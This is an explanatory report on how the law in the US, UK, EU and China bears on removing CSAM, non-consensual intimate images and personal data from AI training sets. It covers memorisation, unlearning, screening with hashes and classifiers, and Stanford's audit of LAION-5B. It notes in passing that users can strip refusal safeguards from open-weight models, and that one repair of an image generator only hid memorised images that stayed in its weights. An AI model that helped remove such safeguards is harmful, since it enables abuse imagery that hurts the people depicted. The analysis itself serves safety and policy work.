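# Legal duties to remove illegal and personal data from AI training sets, and their effect on model safety

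## What it means to remove data from an AI system

Developers build AI models, the programs behind chatbots and image generators, from very large collections of text and images that nobody reads in full, much of it copied from the web. Some of this material is child sexual abuse material (CSAM), which includes images, video and other depictions of the sexual abuse or exploitation of a child and is a crime to possess in most countries. Some is intimate imagery posted online without the consent of the person shown, and a great deal more identifies ordinary people. Laws in several jurisdictions require or pressure developers to remove such material. The word "remove" is imprecise here because a model is not a store of files, and a developer can delete a picture from one place while it remains in several others.

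### From the web to the weights

A model's training set is the data it learns from. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review by more than 100 independent experts, divides the making of a general-purpose model into stages. Developers first gather and clean the data. In pretraining, they run billions or trillions of examples through the model, which takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. In post-training, they train the model further on chosen examples, rewarding the outputs they want and penalising the rest. Most safety training happens at this stage, including training the model to decline certain requests. Finally, developers build the model into a larger system, often with filters that check inputs and outputs.

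Training changes the model's weights, the numbers inside it that determine its behaviour. Image generators show how. As Kowalczuk, Hintersdorf and colleagues (2025) explain in *Finding Dori*, training spoils a picture with random noise and has the model predict the noise. The training software then measures the error and shifts the weights slightly in the direction that would have made it smaller. In simplified form:

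new weights = old weights − η × g(picture, old weights)

Here g is the gradient, the direction in which the error grows fastest, and η is a small number that sets the step size. The process then repeats a very large number of times, each time with the next set of pictures.

After the last training step that uses the picture, it plays no further part in training. The model's weights are in a separate file with no link to the picture, so deleting the picture doesn't change them. Developers can't simply subtract the step's effect either, because every later step started from weights that earlier steps had altered. *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think*, by Bogen, Cooper and colleagues (2024), a group of more than thirty computer scientists and lawyers, begins by arguing that deleting information from a model is not like deleting a record from a database. In practice, the paper says,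 removing an item usually means training a new model on a training set that lacks it. For a leading system this would be very expensive, since the *International AI Safety Report 2026* puts the cost of developing one from scratch at hundreds of millions of dollars.

A model's weights retain far more of some training images than of others. Most of what a useful model learns is general, such as what bicycles look like and how captions relate to scenes. But models also memorise some items closely enough to reproduce them. Kowalczuk and colleagues distinguish verbatim memorisation, where the model reliably generates a training image almost pixel for pixel, from a looser kind, where it reproduces only parts, such as the background or a single object. According to *TACO* (2026), a paper on memorisation in image generators, models are more likely to memorise an image if it is repeated in the training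 set or has a specific caption, which ties the image to the words that retrieve it. Newer image models memorise less because their developers remove duplicates more carefully.

Language models also memorize some of their training data. *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (2025) tested 14 models on 200 books and found wide variation. Two large models from Meta appeared to have memorized most of several books and all of a few. So nobody can assume that a model has or hasn't memorized a given item.

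It also matters who holds the weights. The developer of a closed model keeps them on its own machines, lets users reach the model through a website or a programming interface, and can replace the model at any time. Anyone can download and alter the weights of an open-weight model, so nobody can recall them after release.

### One photograph, four removals

Suppose a cycling club posts a picture of a member, Marta, holding a trophy, with her full name in the caption. *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems* (Hong, Hutson et al., 2025) describes how such a picture typically comes to be used in training. A web archive records the page. A dataset curator extracts the picture's web address and caption from the archive and puts them in a table with billions of others. A developer downloads the table, runs a script that fetches each image from its address, and trains a model on the result.

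Their case study, DataComp CommonPool, is a table of this sort with 12.8 billion entries. It overlaps heavily with LAION-5B, an earlier dataset that went offline in December 2023 after a researcher found CSAM in it.

Marta wants the photograph removed. Suppose the curator deletes her row from the table and the developer erases its downloaded copy. This deletion from the dataset protects her from any model trained on the corrected version, but it doesn't change the developer's existing model. If that model memorised the photograph, it can still produce it.

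The developer could instead train a new model on everything except the photograph. This is the only form of deletion from the weights that comes with a firm guarantee. The photograph may still be on the company's disks, since leaving a file out of training does not erase it, and on the club's website. The new model may also still generate images of Marta. Bogen and colleagues give the example of a phone number: a model that has learned what phone numbers look like may generate a particular one even if every record containing it was removed from the training set. Other pictures of Marta could have the same effect. A user who already has the photograph can also include it in a request, and the model can then work from it even though it was not in the training set.

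The developer can instead leave the model unchanged and add a filter that blocks any output resembling the photograph, which is called output suppression. To Marta, this may look like complete removal, and it may be enough for some legal purposes. Bogen and colleagues point to a 2019 ruling in which the EU's highest court required Google to keep certain information out of its search results in EU member states, without necessarily requiring Google to delete it from the underlying storage. But the photograph is still in the dataset, and whatever the model retained of it is still in the weights. If the developer publishes those weights, other people can run the model without the filter.

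Suppression is easy to mistake for deletion from the weights, even for specialists. Kowalczuk and colleagues examined two repairs that cut out the weights thought to be responsible for memorised images in Stable Diffusion v1.4, a widely studied image generator. Before repair, the model reproduced 98% of the test images from their captions. Afterwards the figures were 20% for one repair and zero for the other. Under a more searching test, 99% and 72% of the images came back. The repairs had mostly broken the path from the caption to the picture and left the picture in place. That result concerns one older model, the only one for which researchers have a large public list of memorised images, but it is enough to show that a clean output is weak evidence of clean weights. (Better ways of making a trained model behave as though it had never seen certain data are the aim of a field called machine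 unlearning.)

The remaining issue is circulation, meaning the copies other people hold. When Hong and colleagues wrote, users had downloaded the DataComp datasets more than 2.2 million times, including half a million times in October 2024 alone. If the club takes the photograph down, the address in the table stops working and later users can't download the image, but earlier users keep their copies. People also tend to pass responsibility for removal to others. When a person found their medical records through LAION-5B and asked for their removal, one of the dataset's creators replied that the hosting website was responsible, because the curators "are not hosting any of these images".

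Withdrawing a dataset can leave versions derived from it in circulation. DukeMTMC was one of several prominent datasets that their creators retracted after objections over privacy and ethics. Peng, Mathur and Narayanan (2021) studied this history in *Mitigating dataset harms requires stewardship*. On Princeton's CITP Blog, researchers reported 135 papers that used DukeMTMC or datasets derived from it. At least 116 of them used a derived version, and one such version was still free to download after the original was withdrawn.

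Removal from circulation could still work in Marta's case if the club, the curator and every stranger with a copy of the picture deleted it. But the developer's model, which was trained last spring, would go on producing the picture.

### Abuse imagery, intimate images and personal data

The legal duties attach to three kinds of material, and they work differently because the wrong lies in a different place each time.

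Possessing CSAM is a crime in both the US and England and Wales, even if nobody has complained about it. Section 2252A of the US federal criminal code, in govinfo's *Title 18—Crimes and Criminal Procedure*, punishes anyone who knowingly possesses it with up to ten years in prison, or twenty if an image shows a child under twelve. The same section provides a defence for a person who had fewer than three images, let nobody but the police see them, and promptly destroyed or reported them. A developer who discovers several hundred in a training set would not qualify. In England and Wales, the *Criminal Justice Act 1988* makes it an offence to have an indecent photograph of a child, or a "pseudo-photograph" (an image that merely appears to be one). The accused has a defence if they can prove that they had a legitimate reason for having it, that they had not seen it and had no cause to suspect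 what it was, or that they received it unasked and did not keep it for an unreasonable time.

An intimate picture of an adult is harder to judge because its legality can depend on consent, which the picture itself does not show. The same file may be lawful on one person's phone and a serious wrong on a public website. The law therefore relies on the person depicted to report it. The US TAKE IT DOWN Act makes it a crime to publish such images without consent. According to the FTC, the consumer protection agency that enforces the reporting process, the Act also requires online platforms to set up a way to report these images and to remove a reported image within 48 hours. The platforms' duty took effect on 19 May 2026, according to the National Law Review (2026). Complying with it removes an image from the platform but does not, by itself, remove it from a training set that already contains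 it.

Personal data is the broadest kind and generally the most innocent. Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), it covers virtually any information relating to an identifiable person, so a law that banned possessing it would ban much of the web. Hong and colleagues stress that a face in a photograph counts as personal data even if the photograph is on a public website. They estimated that CommonPool contains at least 136,000 images of people's CVs, and that its curators' face-blurring tool missed at least 100 million images with real human faces.

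The GDPR gives individuals the right to have their personal data erased in some circumstances. *The right to erasure (Articles 17 & 19 of the GDPR)*, from Ireland's Data Protection Commission, lists the grounds for erasure, including withdrawn consent and unlawful processing, and the exceptions, such as freedom of expression and scientific research. An organisation that made the data public must also take reasonable steps to tell others who are processing it that the person wants links and copies erased, but this duty does not require the organisation to ensure that they erase them.

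The categories overlap. An intimate picture of a named adult is also personal data, and a sexually explicit picture of a seventeen-year-old is CSAM under US federal law even if the seventeen-year-old consented.

### Detection, refusal and incapacity

Removing material from a training set is supposed to make the resulting model safer, and "safer" can mean several things. One is detection, which means recognising prohibited material in an input or output. For example, a photo-sharing service might run each upload through a classifier, a model that estimates whether an item belongs to a category, and hold back any picture the classifier rates as a probable intimate image.

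Refusal is when a model declines a request it could otherwise attempt. For example, a chatbot asked for a private citizen's home address declines to give it, even though the address is in its weights.

Incapacity means that the model cannot produce certain content, whether or not it would refuse to. A model trained only on photographs of birds cannot draw a convincing passport, no matter how the user words the request.

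Incapacity is the most attractive of these for an open-weight model. Refusal is a trained behavior, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that users can remove safeguards from open-weight models more easily than from closed ones. But restoring a missing ability takes data and effort. This is the main safety argument for data filtering, which removes chosen material before training starts.

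Detection and refusal, by contrast, both require some knowledge of the content to be blocked. Bogen and colleagues use Spiderman as an example. A filter that keeps Spiderman out of a model's outputs has to recognise him, and it probably learned to do so from pictures of him. A developer that removes Spiderman from the model might therefore still need another part of the system to recognise him. This problem predates generative AI. Facebook once tried to stop the spread of intimate images by asking people to upload the pictures they feared others would post, so that the company could recognise and remove them.

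A model may be able to recognise and decline material that was never in its training data. A language model can learn what abuse imagery is from statutes, news reports and charity websites without being trained on any, and that may be enough for it to refuse a written request. Recognising an unlabelled picture seems harder.

Models also generalise beyond their training data, which helps them detect prohibited material that was removed but makes removal less likely to leave them unable to produce it. Bogen and colleagues show that CommonCanvas, an image generator trained only on openly licensed pictures, still produces a recognisable Mickey Mouse when asked, apparently because its training set included people's holiday photos from Disney World. This is weaker evidence of generalisation than it first appears, because those photos did show Mickey Mouse. The developers had excluded unlicensed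 copyrighted images of the character, but not every image of him. A cleaner test would be to train two otherwise identical models, one with the prohibited material and one without, and compare what each could produce, recognise and refuse. Running that test with CSAM would be a crime in most countries.

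## Which laws require removal, and from what

None of the statutes below explicitly orders an AI developer to remove abuse imagery or intimate images from a training set. Instead, they give developers reason to remove them by making the files legally risky to keep or the finished product hard to sell. The statutes also apply at different times, and this timing largely determines whether a duty covers the training set, the weights or neither. Possession law applies when a company holds a prohibited file, takedown law when somebody complains, and the EU's AI Act when a company puts a system on the market.

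### Holding the files

Criminal laws on possession don't mention AI, but they apply to a training set much as they would to a box of photographs. In the US, section 2252A of Title 18 of the U.S. Code covers anyone who knowingly possesses a computer disk "or any other material that contains an image" of child sexual abuse. (American statutes still use the older term "child pornography".) A disk with one such image among five billion legal ones still meets that description. The requirement that possession be knowing protects most developers.

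Suppose a developer downloads a table of two billion web addresses and captions, and some of the addresses lead to child sexual abuse material (CSAM). The table is text and, on an ordinary reading, contains no images, so holding it is not possession of CSAM. The developer then runs a script that downloads every picture. The company's disks now contain CSAM, but nobody there knows. Months later, a classifier flags a file and an employee confirms that it is CSAM, and from then on the company knowingly possesses it.

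The law is less clear when a developer has reason to suspect that a dataset contains illegal images but doesn't know which files they are. Researchers at Stanford University screened LAION-5B, the dataset that went offline in 2023, and found more than 3,000 entries of likely CSAM, according to the Office of Senator John Cornyn's *Cornyn, Kim Introduce Bill to Combat AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material* (2025). A developer who had a full downloaded copy and read that news had good reason to think that its disks held abuse images, but couldn't tell which files they were. The statutory section doesn't address whether this is knowing possession. American criminal law can treat deliberate avoidance of a fact as knowledge of it, so a developer who carries on without checking takes a real risk. But suspecting that a vast collection contains something illegal is different from knowing that a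 particular file is illegal, and a defendant would certainly argue this.

A dataset of links carries less legal risk than a dataset of files, but it still carries some. Section 2252A also punishes anyone who "knowingly accesses with intent to view" such an image, so a curator who opens a suspicious address to check its contents may be liable even without saving anything. A separate paragraph covers people who advertise, promote or present material in a way that reflects a belief that it shows the abuse of a real child. That description doesn't fit a curator who has no idea what an address leads to, but a curator who keeps publishing the table after receiving a list of the offending rows is in a much weaker position. The section does not mention links or datasets, and its application to them is uncertain.

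The law punishes distributing CSAM more severely than possessing it. Knowingly receiving or distributing it carries five to twenty years in prison, whereas a first conviction for possession carries no minimum. People harmed by either offence can also sue for damages, including punitive damages. Dataset curators therefore have a strong reason to publish image URLs and let users download the images themselves, which also moves most of the criminal risk to the users.

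In England and Wales the accused has more to prove. The Criminal Justice Act 1988 gives a defence to a person who had not seen the image and had no cause to suspect what it was. A company that copied pictures from the open web in 2021 could plausibly argue that it had no cause to suspect any of them. Now that illegal images have been found in LAION-5B, a company that does the same without screening would find that harder to argue. The offence again concerns photographs and pseudo-photographs, so a list of web addresses seems to fall outside it until somebody downloads the pictures.

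It is less clear whether possession law covers model weights. There is some case that it does, because a model that has memorised a photograph can sometimes reproduce it almost pixel for pixel. But the law firm Osborne Clarke's *Tandem laws expand UK online safety regime with new duties, criminal liability* (2026) describes models tuned to generate CSAM as "not currently caught by existing legislation" in the UK, even though it is already illegal to make or possess the images they produce. The *Crime and Policing Act 2026* fills that gap with a new offence of making or possessing such a generator, though the offence was not yet in force in August 2026. Parliament would have had little need for the offence if possession law already covered weights. That inference concerns models adapted for abuse, and doesn't settle the position of an ordinary image generator trained on billions of pictures,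 a few of them illegal.

Neither country's possession offence sets a fixed deadline for a developer to delete the material. Where the defences mention time, they refer only to prompt action or a reasonable period. Separate duties to report and preserve what a company finds can also prevent it from simply deleting the material.

### Whether anyone has to search

Although much depends on what developers know, US law does not require them to look for CSAM. The Congressional Research Service (2022) found no federal law requiring online providers to monitor their services for it. Providers must report violations to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, but they need not "affirmatively search, screen, or scan" for them. As of January 2026, the reporting section of the U.S. Code still disclaimed any duty to monitor users. Congress has, however, raised the maximum fine for a first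 knowing failure to report from $150,000, in the U.S. Code (2022), to $850,000 for the largest providers.

This discourages companies from searching their data. A company that never looks has nothing to report and does not knowingly possess illegal material, unless a court decides that its ignorance was deliberate. Once screening finds a match, the company has to report it and knows that it possesses the material. Many providers do search voluntarily, as the Congressional Research Service notes, but federal law does little to reward them for it.

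Britain comes closer to a duty to search, though the duty falls on platforms. Under the Online Safety Act 2023, regulated services must take proactive steps against a list of "priority offences", which already includes sharing intimate images without consent, according to the law firm ZwillGen's *Intimate Images*. In *Platforms must take stronger action to combat child sexual abuse material online* (2026), published on 16 November, Ofcom announced that sites and apps must also introduce more robust measures against such material. These rules concern what people can post and find on a service, rather than training images stored on a company's own servers.

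According to Osborne Clarke, Ofcom considers a chatbot to be outside the Online Safety Act if users interact only with the chatbot, it does not search multiple websites or databases to answer, and it does not generate pornography. Ministers can now extend the Act to "AI services" to address the risks of illegal AI-generated content and the use of these services to commit priority offences. Any extension would therefore most naturally apply to what a chatbot produces, not to the data used to train it.

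In the EU, searching for CSAM remains optional even for platforms. *AI-Generated CSAM* (2026), by INHOPE, the international network of hotlines that handle reports of abuse imagery, explains that a temporary legal framework lets online services detect, report and remove CSAM voluntarily until 3 April 2028. A permanent regulation, still under negotiation, would address online services' responsibility to assess risks and to detect and remove the material. None of these rules expressly requires developers to search their training sets.

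### Receiving a report

Britain's Crime and Policing Act, which became law on 29 April 2026, sets a 48-hour limit for removing reported intimate images, the same as the US TAKE IT DOWN Act. The Washington Examiner's *Senators introduce bipartisan bill to purge child sexual abuse from AI training* reports that President Trump signed the US act in May 2025.

The British duty applies to user-to-user services, where people can see what others post, and to search services. The UK government's *Delegated powers memorandum* (2026), written shortly before the Act passed, sets out how it works. The person depicted, or somebody acting for them, sends the service a report. They must declare that content on the service is an intimate image shared without consent, say who is reporting it, give enough information to find the image, and include contact details. The service must then take down the image,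 and any content that is "the same, or substantially the same", as soon as reasonably practicable and within 48 hours at most. A search service must make sure that people no longer encounter the image in its results.

The duty has two limits. A service doesn't have to act if it considers that the content isn't an intimate image within the law, or that the person reporting it is neither its subject nor acting for them. And the clause in Parallel Parliament's *Crime and Policing Bill Debate* (2026) requires "proportionate systems and processes" designed to take content down, which does not quite guarantee that every reported image will be removed on time. But if Ofcom formally orders a service to remove intimate images, the recipient of the order commits a crime by failing to comply, as Osborne Clarke explains.

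A photo-sharing site might also train an image generator on its users' uploads. If a woman reports an intimate picture of herself, and the site takes down the post and two near-identical copies within two days, must it also delete a fourth copy in its training folder?

The British duty, as worded, probably doesn't cover the fourth copy, which is in the training folder. A valid report concerns content "present on the service", and the remedy is to take it down from there, but users can't see the training folder. The American duty likewise applies to platforms and the images they carry, and ZwillGen finds significant similarities between the two schemes. Neither gives the woman a clear way to have the fourth copy deleted, and neither requires the company to retrain a model already trained on it. An AI developer that runs no platform or search engine, and scraped the picture before the site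 removed it, receives no report. Data protection law, with its separate right to erasure, is her better route to both deletion and retraining.

Takedown law could still help to clean training sets by producing better lists of what to remove. Ministers must designate a registry to give internet companies information about non-consensual intimate images, and the UK government's *Crime and Policing Act overarching factsheet* names the Revenge Porn Helpline, a British support service for victims, as a possible example. If the registry supplied digital fingerprints of these images, a developer with access could compare its training files with them, although the takedown duty does not require developers to do so. Ofcom (2026) warned companies in September that they had only weeks left to introduce measures against illegal intimate images and deepfakes, but the warning was about the spread of this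 material on platforms.

The same Act also sets a much stricter standard for deletion. Section 102 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* allows a court to order a person convicted of certain intimate-image offences to put the picture "beyond use". For stored data, this means nobody can recover it. The section also defines a photograph to include data "capable of conversion" into one. A lawyer could try to argue that this covers the weights of a model that has memorised the picture, since the right prompt converts them into something very close to it.

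One obvious difficulty with the argument is that the same weights can be converted into almost any picture. The argument also has little practical effect, because a court can make the order only against a convicted offender, and only for images in the offender's possession or control. It could not make the order against a developer who had committed no offence. In July 2026 the section was not yet in force.

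### Placing a system on the market

The newest duty comes from two prohibitions that *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) added to Article 5 of the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence. The rest of the regulation mostly simplifies the Act. Since 2 December 2026, the prohibitions have applied in all 27 member states without further national legislation, and to foreign companies that offer their systems in the EU.

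The operative text is in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), an online edition of the regulation. Article 5(1)(ba) covers systems that generate or manipulate realistic images, video or audio of an identifiable person's intimate parts, or of that person in sexually explicit activity, without their explicit consent. Article 5(1)(bb) covers systems that generate or manipulate CSAM. It uses the definitions in Directive 2011/93/EU, the EU's existing criminal-law directive on child sexual abuse, and does not require the material to be realistic or the child to be identifiable.

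Read alone, those two points would ban a great many image generators, because a general-purpose generator can be made to produce almost anything. Paragraph 1a therefore narrows them. A provider, meaning the company that places the system on the market or puts it into service, breaks the rule in either of two situations:

- The system's intended purpose is to generate or manipulate the prohibited material. "Nudification" apps, which turn a photograph of a clothed person into a nude one, are the plain example.
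- The system has some other purpose, but the prohibited output is "a reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" that users can get without significant technical modification, and the system lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards to prevent it reliably and to correct misuse that people observe or report.

The second situation matters most for ordinary developers, and it applies only when both of its conditions are met. A general image generator that users can easily misuse is lawful if its safeguards are good enough. A generator with no safeguards is lawful if the output is not foreseeable, cannot be reproduced, or takes serious technical work to obtain. Users of a system, whom the Act calls deployers, break the rule only if they use the system for the purpose of making the material.

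Training data comes up in recital 12. A recital is a passage at the front of an EU law that explains its purpose. It can guide a court's reading of the articles but creates no obligation. Recital 12 lists measures that safeguards "could include". The first is data cleaning. The others are refusal training, careful design of prompts and controls on outputs, checks on requests as they arrive, content classification and filtering, limits on use, detection of abuse, and a way for people to report problems.

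The EU prohibits developers from selling a system that readily produces this material. It names cleaning the training set as one measure that might help, but does not require it. Suppose a company called Aster carefully removes every intimate image from its training set, but its generator will still undress a person in a photograph that a user uploads. Aster may well be in breach. Suppose another company, Birch, does no cleaning, but its filters prevent even determined testers from getting prohibited material out of the system. Birch passes the AI Act's test. If there is CSAM on its disks, it still has the possession problem described above, because the AI Act does not address possession and recital 15 leaves criminal law in place.

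The timing supports the same conclusion, because the prohibition on providers applies when a system reaches the market or goes into service, not when a company collects data or trains a model. Under Recital 12, the rule should also not stop providers from developing the technical ability to generate images and video.

A new Article 4a in the same regulation imposes a direct duty to delete. It allows developers, in exceptional cases, to use sensitive personal data such as health records to find and correct bias in a system. They must delete the data once they have corrected the bias or the retention period has ended, whichever comes first. Article 4a therefore specifies what must be deleted, by whom and when, while Article 5 contains no such provision for intimate images or CSAM in a training set.

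Cleaning could still become compulsory in practice. Under the European Union's recital 12, safeguards are adequate if they match "state-of-the-art measures" and demonstrably prevent the material or sufficiently reduce its likelihood. If every leading developer screens its training data, a company that doesn't will struggle to argue that its safeguards are state of the art. Paragraph 1a also lists a system's "training" among the features that can make prohibited output foreseeable, so a regulator could reasonably regard a generator trained on unscreened web images as more foreseeably dangerous than one trained on screened ones.

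The pressure to clean training data should be strongest on developers of open-weight models. A company that has published its weights can't block a request, suspend an account or update a filter on other people's machines, so some of the safeguards in recital 12 will work poorly or not at all. The recital says corrective measures should be reasonable given how a provider released its system, and it mentions open-source releases by name. But the test also depends on whether users can get the material "without requiring significant technical modification". The regulation doesn't define that phrase, so it is unclear whether removing a model's refusals counts as significant if an amateur can do it in an afternoon. A developer who fears that it doesn't has a strong reason to rely on cleaning, which users can't switch off.

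The article requires safeguards that "reliably prevent" the output, while its recital would accept measures that "sufficiently reduce" the likelihood of that output. No filter stops everything, so this difference could decide cases. The article is binding, but a court may well use the recital to interpret "reliably".

The prohibition on CSAM systems has an exception where national law recognises a "without right" defence. *The 2026 revision of the AI Act* (Radel-Cormann, 2026) explains that the phrase lets member states protect conduct that has, for example, a medical or scientific purpose. Recital 13 extends this protection to some testing of AI systems.

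Criminal law is moving in the same direction, more slowly. In June 2026 the European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states, reached a provisional agreement to revise Directive 2011/93/EU. According to INHOPE, the revised rules cover AI-generated CSAM and AI systems specifically designed or adapted to produce it. At the start of December the revision still needed formal adoption, after which each member state would have to write it into national law. The revision is aimed at tools for abuse and does not obviously cover a general-purpose model that had a few illegal images in its training data.

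### Rules written for training data

Two other texts directly address the contents of a training set, but neither is an ordinary binding statute. One is China's national standard GB/T 45654-2025, on the security of generative AI services, which limits illegal content in training data and includes tests of whether the finished model refuses prohibited requests. The prefix GB/T means the standard is recommended, not mandatory. "Illegal content" in China also covers far more than sexual imagery, including a good deal of political speech, so the standard is not mainly aimed at removing CSAM.

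In the EU, Article 5 treats data cleaning and refusal training as alternative ways to reach an acceptable result, so a provider can use one to make up for weakness in the other. The Chinese standard examines both, and good results on one don't excuse failures on the other. A limit on illegal content depends on how much of it a collection contains, whereas a single image is enough for a possession offence.

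The *PROACTIV Artificial Intelligence Data Act of 2025* (U.S. Congress, 2025), a bill that Senators John Cornyn and Andy Kim introduced in July 2025, responds to the finding about LAION-5B. It would give the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal standards agency, one year to publish a framework for detecting, removing and reporting CSAM in training data. The framework would apply to AI developers and to companies that specialise in preparing training data, but not to businesses that only build someone else's model into their products. It would cover datasets gathered for AI training with automated crawlers or scrapers, which include most large web datasets.

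The framework would be voluntary. To encourage developers to follow it, the bill would require courts to dismiss claims against them for detecting, removing or reporting CSAM in line with the framework. This protection would not cover intentional misconduct, malice, recklessness or gross negligence. It would partly reduce the incentive not to look for CSAM, since a company that searched in the approved way would face less legal risk from what it found.

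It is unclear whether the bill protects developers from criminal prosecution and prison terms. The Office of Senator John Cornyn says it ensures that companies acting in good faith "aren't legally punished" for accidentally handling CSAM. But the bill provides that "no cause of action" may be brought against them, which is the language of civil lawsuits. It does not amend section 2252A or mention immunity from prosecution.

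The bill concerns CSAM "in" datasets, but LAION-5B, the case that prompted it, was a table of links and captions that didn't contain the images themselves. Such a table would still count as a covered dataset. The framework could presumably include checking what the links lead to, though the bill doesn't spell this out.

The bill looks unlikely to pass. The Senate referred it to the commerce committee on the day it was introduced, and BillTrack50, a legislation tracker, lists no later action. It was still in committee in July 2026, according to PolicySoup, another tracker. It will lapse if it isn't enacted before the current Congress ends in early January 2027.

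### The duties side by side

| Rule | Trigger | Who it binds | What must go, and by when | Training set? | Weights? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US possession offence | Knowingly holding an image | Everyone | CSAM; no fixed number of days | Yes for files, probably not for links | Unclear |
| England and Wales possession offence | Holding an image, subject to defences | Everyone | CSAM; no fixed number of days | Yes for files, probably not for links | Probably not; a new offence covers abuse-image generators but was not in force in August 2026 |
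| US TAKE IT DOWN Act | A report | Online platforms | The reported intimate image, within 48 hours | Not directly | No |
| UK Crime and Policing Act, takedown duty | A report | User-to-user and search services | The reported image and near-identical copies, within 48 hours | Probably not | No |
| EU AI Act, Article 5(1)(ba) and (bb) | Marketing a system, putting it into service or misusing it | Providers, and deployers who intend the output | No listed data; adequate safeguards from 2 December 2026 | Only as one possible safeguard | Indirectly, through what the system can produce |
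| China, GB/T 45654-2025 | Providing a generative AI service (recommended standard) | Service providers | Illegal content above the set limits | Yes | No, but it tests refusals |
| US PROACTIV bill | None; voluntary and not enacted | Developers and data collectors | CSAM; no deadline for removal | Yes | No |

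## Finding abuse imagery in a dataset, reporting it and deleting it

A developer that searches its training set for CSAM is looking for perhaps a few thousand files among billions, and in most countries its staff can't freely open what they find. The work therefore depends on software that compares or scores pictures without showing them to anyone, and on a few organisations with legal permission to look. The steps, in order, are:

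1. Compare each file's hash, a kind of digital fingerprint, with lists of hashes of known CSAM.
2. Run a classifier over the remaining files to look for abuse images that no list contains yet.
3. Send the likely cases to people who may lawfully view them.
4. Report what they confirm, including where it came from.
5. Preserve the reported material for as long as the law requires, in a locked store away from the training data.
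6. Delete every other copy, and the matching row in any table of links.
7. Tell everyone else who holds the dataset.

The order matters because the tools used in the first two steps make mistakes, and a mistaken report to the police does far more harm than a mistaken deletion.

### Matching known files

Child-protection organisations compute hashes of the abuse images they have confirmed and share the lists. A company can then recognise a known image without having a copy to compare it with. Under the US provision in Counsel Stack's *18 U.S.C. § 2258C*, the identifiers that companies receive from earlier reports may include hashes but not the images themselves.

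An exact hash, such as MD5 or SHA-1, depends on every bit of a file. Identical files always have the same hash, but if a website resizes a picture or saves it at a lower quality, the hash changes completely. Exact hashes therefore miss every altered copy of an illegal picture. They almost never flag a lawful picture by accident. There are about 3.4 × 10³⁸ possible MD5 hashes, so if a developer compared 5.8 billion images with a list of 16 million, the chance of even one accidental match would be less than one in a billion billion.

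A perceptual hash is designed so that similar pictures have similar hashes. The best-known tool of this kind is Microsoft's PhotoDNA. Roughly speaking, the software reduces a picture to its broad pattern of light and dark, turns that pattern into a set of numbers, and measures how far the numbers are from those of each listed image. It flags the picture if

distance to the nearest listed hash ≤ t

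where t is a threshold that the operator chooses. A low threshold catches only close copies. A higher one also catches copies that somebody has altered more heavily, but it begins to catch unrelated pictures that happen to have a similar arrangement of light and shade. How much a perceptual match proves therefore depends on the threshold, which outsiders usually don't know.

Neither kind of hash can find an image that isn't on a list, so finding new abuse images requires a classifier. *Who's in and who's out* (2024), an audit of the CommonPool dataset, warns that a search with no matches can't show whether a dataset contains unknown CSAM, let alone intimate images of adults.

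### Five million false alarms

Suppose a dataset contains 5 billion images, 5,000 of them illegal. The developer's classifier flags 90% of the illegal images (its recall) and 0.1% of the lawful ones (its false-positive rate).

illegal images flagged = 0.9 × 5,000 = 4,500

lawful images flagged = 0.001 × 4,999,995,000 ≈ 5,000,000

share of flagged images that are illegal ≈ 4,500 ÷ 5,004,500 ≈ 0.09%

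Only about one in 1,100 flagged images is illegal, because lawful images outnumber illegal ones by a million to one. Even a classifier with a tiny error rate on lawful images will flag far more of them than there are illegal images. At ten seconds per image, one person working full time would need about seven years to check all the flagged images.

Now suppose the developer matches hashes first, and the lists cover 3,000 of the 5,000 illegal images. With a strict threshold, the developer finds those 3,000 with few errors, and a reviewer can confirm them in a day or two. The classifier then catches 1,800 of the remaining 2,000, for a total of 4,800. Hash matching does not reduce the classifier's 5 million false alarms.

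The confirmed images can, however, narrow the search. Image datasets often come with an embedding for each picture, a list of numbers that is similar for pictures with similar content. Software can compare embeddings to find the pictures most similar to a confirmed image without anyone looking at them. The Stanford researchers who screened LAION-5B used this method on one segment of the dataset. According to MediaPost's *AI Data Trained On Models Containing Child Sexual Abuse*, they started with 27 PhotoDNA matches and retrieved 2,773 similar pictures, of which 1,954 were still online. PhotoDNA matched 88 of the pictures still online, or 4.5%.

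In a pool like that, the classifier from the example would flag about 79 of the 88 illegal images and only 2 of the others. It would do worse in practice, because a classifier is most likely to get lawful pictures wrong when they resemble abuse images. But even if its false-positive rate were fifty times higher, it would flag only 93 lawful images, and nearly half of its flags would be correct. However, this method finds only images that resemble known abuse images. An abuse image unlike any of them would still be among the 5 million flags, if the classifier caught it at all.

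A developer can also set different standards for deleting and reporting. Deleting all 5 million flagged images would remove 0.1% of its dataset and hardly affect the finished model. Reporting them all would severely burden the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), the US clearinghouse for such reports. NCMEC's *The Work Never Stops* (2026) counts 21.3 million reports from all companies and members of the public in 2025, and one developer's false alarms would add nearly a quarter to that total.

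So it makes sense to delete on weak evidence and report only on strong evidence. But a developer could also delete all the suspect images without opening them and report nothing. This would remove the 4,500 abuse images from the dataset but leave them online, and nobody would learn where they came from. US law probably permits this, because the duty to report depends on actual knowledge, and a one-in-1,100 chance that an image shows abuse falls well short of that.

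### How Stanford searched LAION-5B

*Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models* (Thiel, 2023) is the fullest public account of such a search. David Thiel was chief technologist of the Stanford Internet Observatory, a research group that studied harmful uses of technology.

According to 404 Media's *Largest Dataset Powering AI Images Removed* (2023), the work followed a tip from the AI researcher Alex Champandard, who had found an entry in LAION-5B with a caption that appeared to describe child exploitation. In August 2022, somebody had reported a similar entry to Hugging Face, a site that hosted the dataset, and an engineer who had worked on LAION-5B replied seven months later.

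Thiel's team couldn't simply open the links, since most American institutions have no legal right to view CSAM, even to verify it. Thiel told Hendrix (2023), in *Exposing the Rotten Reality of AI Training Data*, that the team instead sent web addresses to the PhotoDNA service, which fetched each picture and checked it against known material. The service accepted five addresses a second by default, so checking all 5.8 billion would have taken about 37 years. The team therefore began with the entries that LAION's own software had rated most likely to be sexually explicit.

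The team passed the matches to the Canadian Centre for Child Protection (C3P), a charity whose staff may lawfully view the material. The staff confirmed some matches, rejected others, and marked cases where they couldn't judge the person's age. This had to happen before the team searched for images similar to each match. Thiel pointed out that a false match, such as a photo of a toaster, would have spoiled that search.

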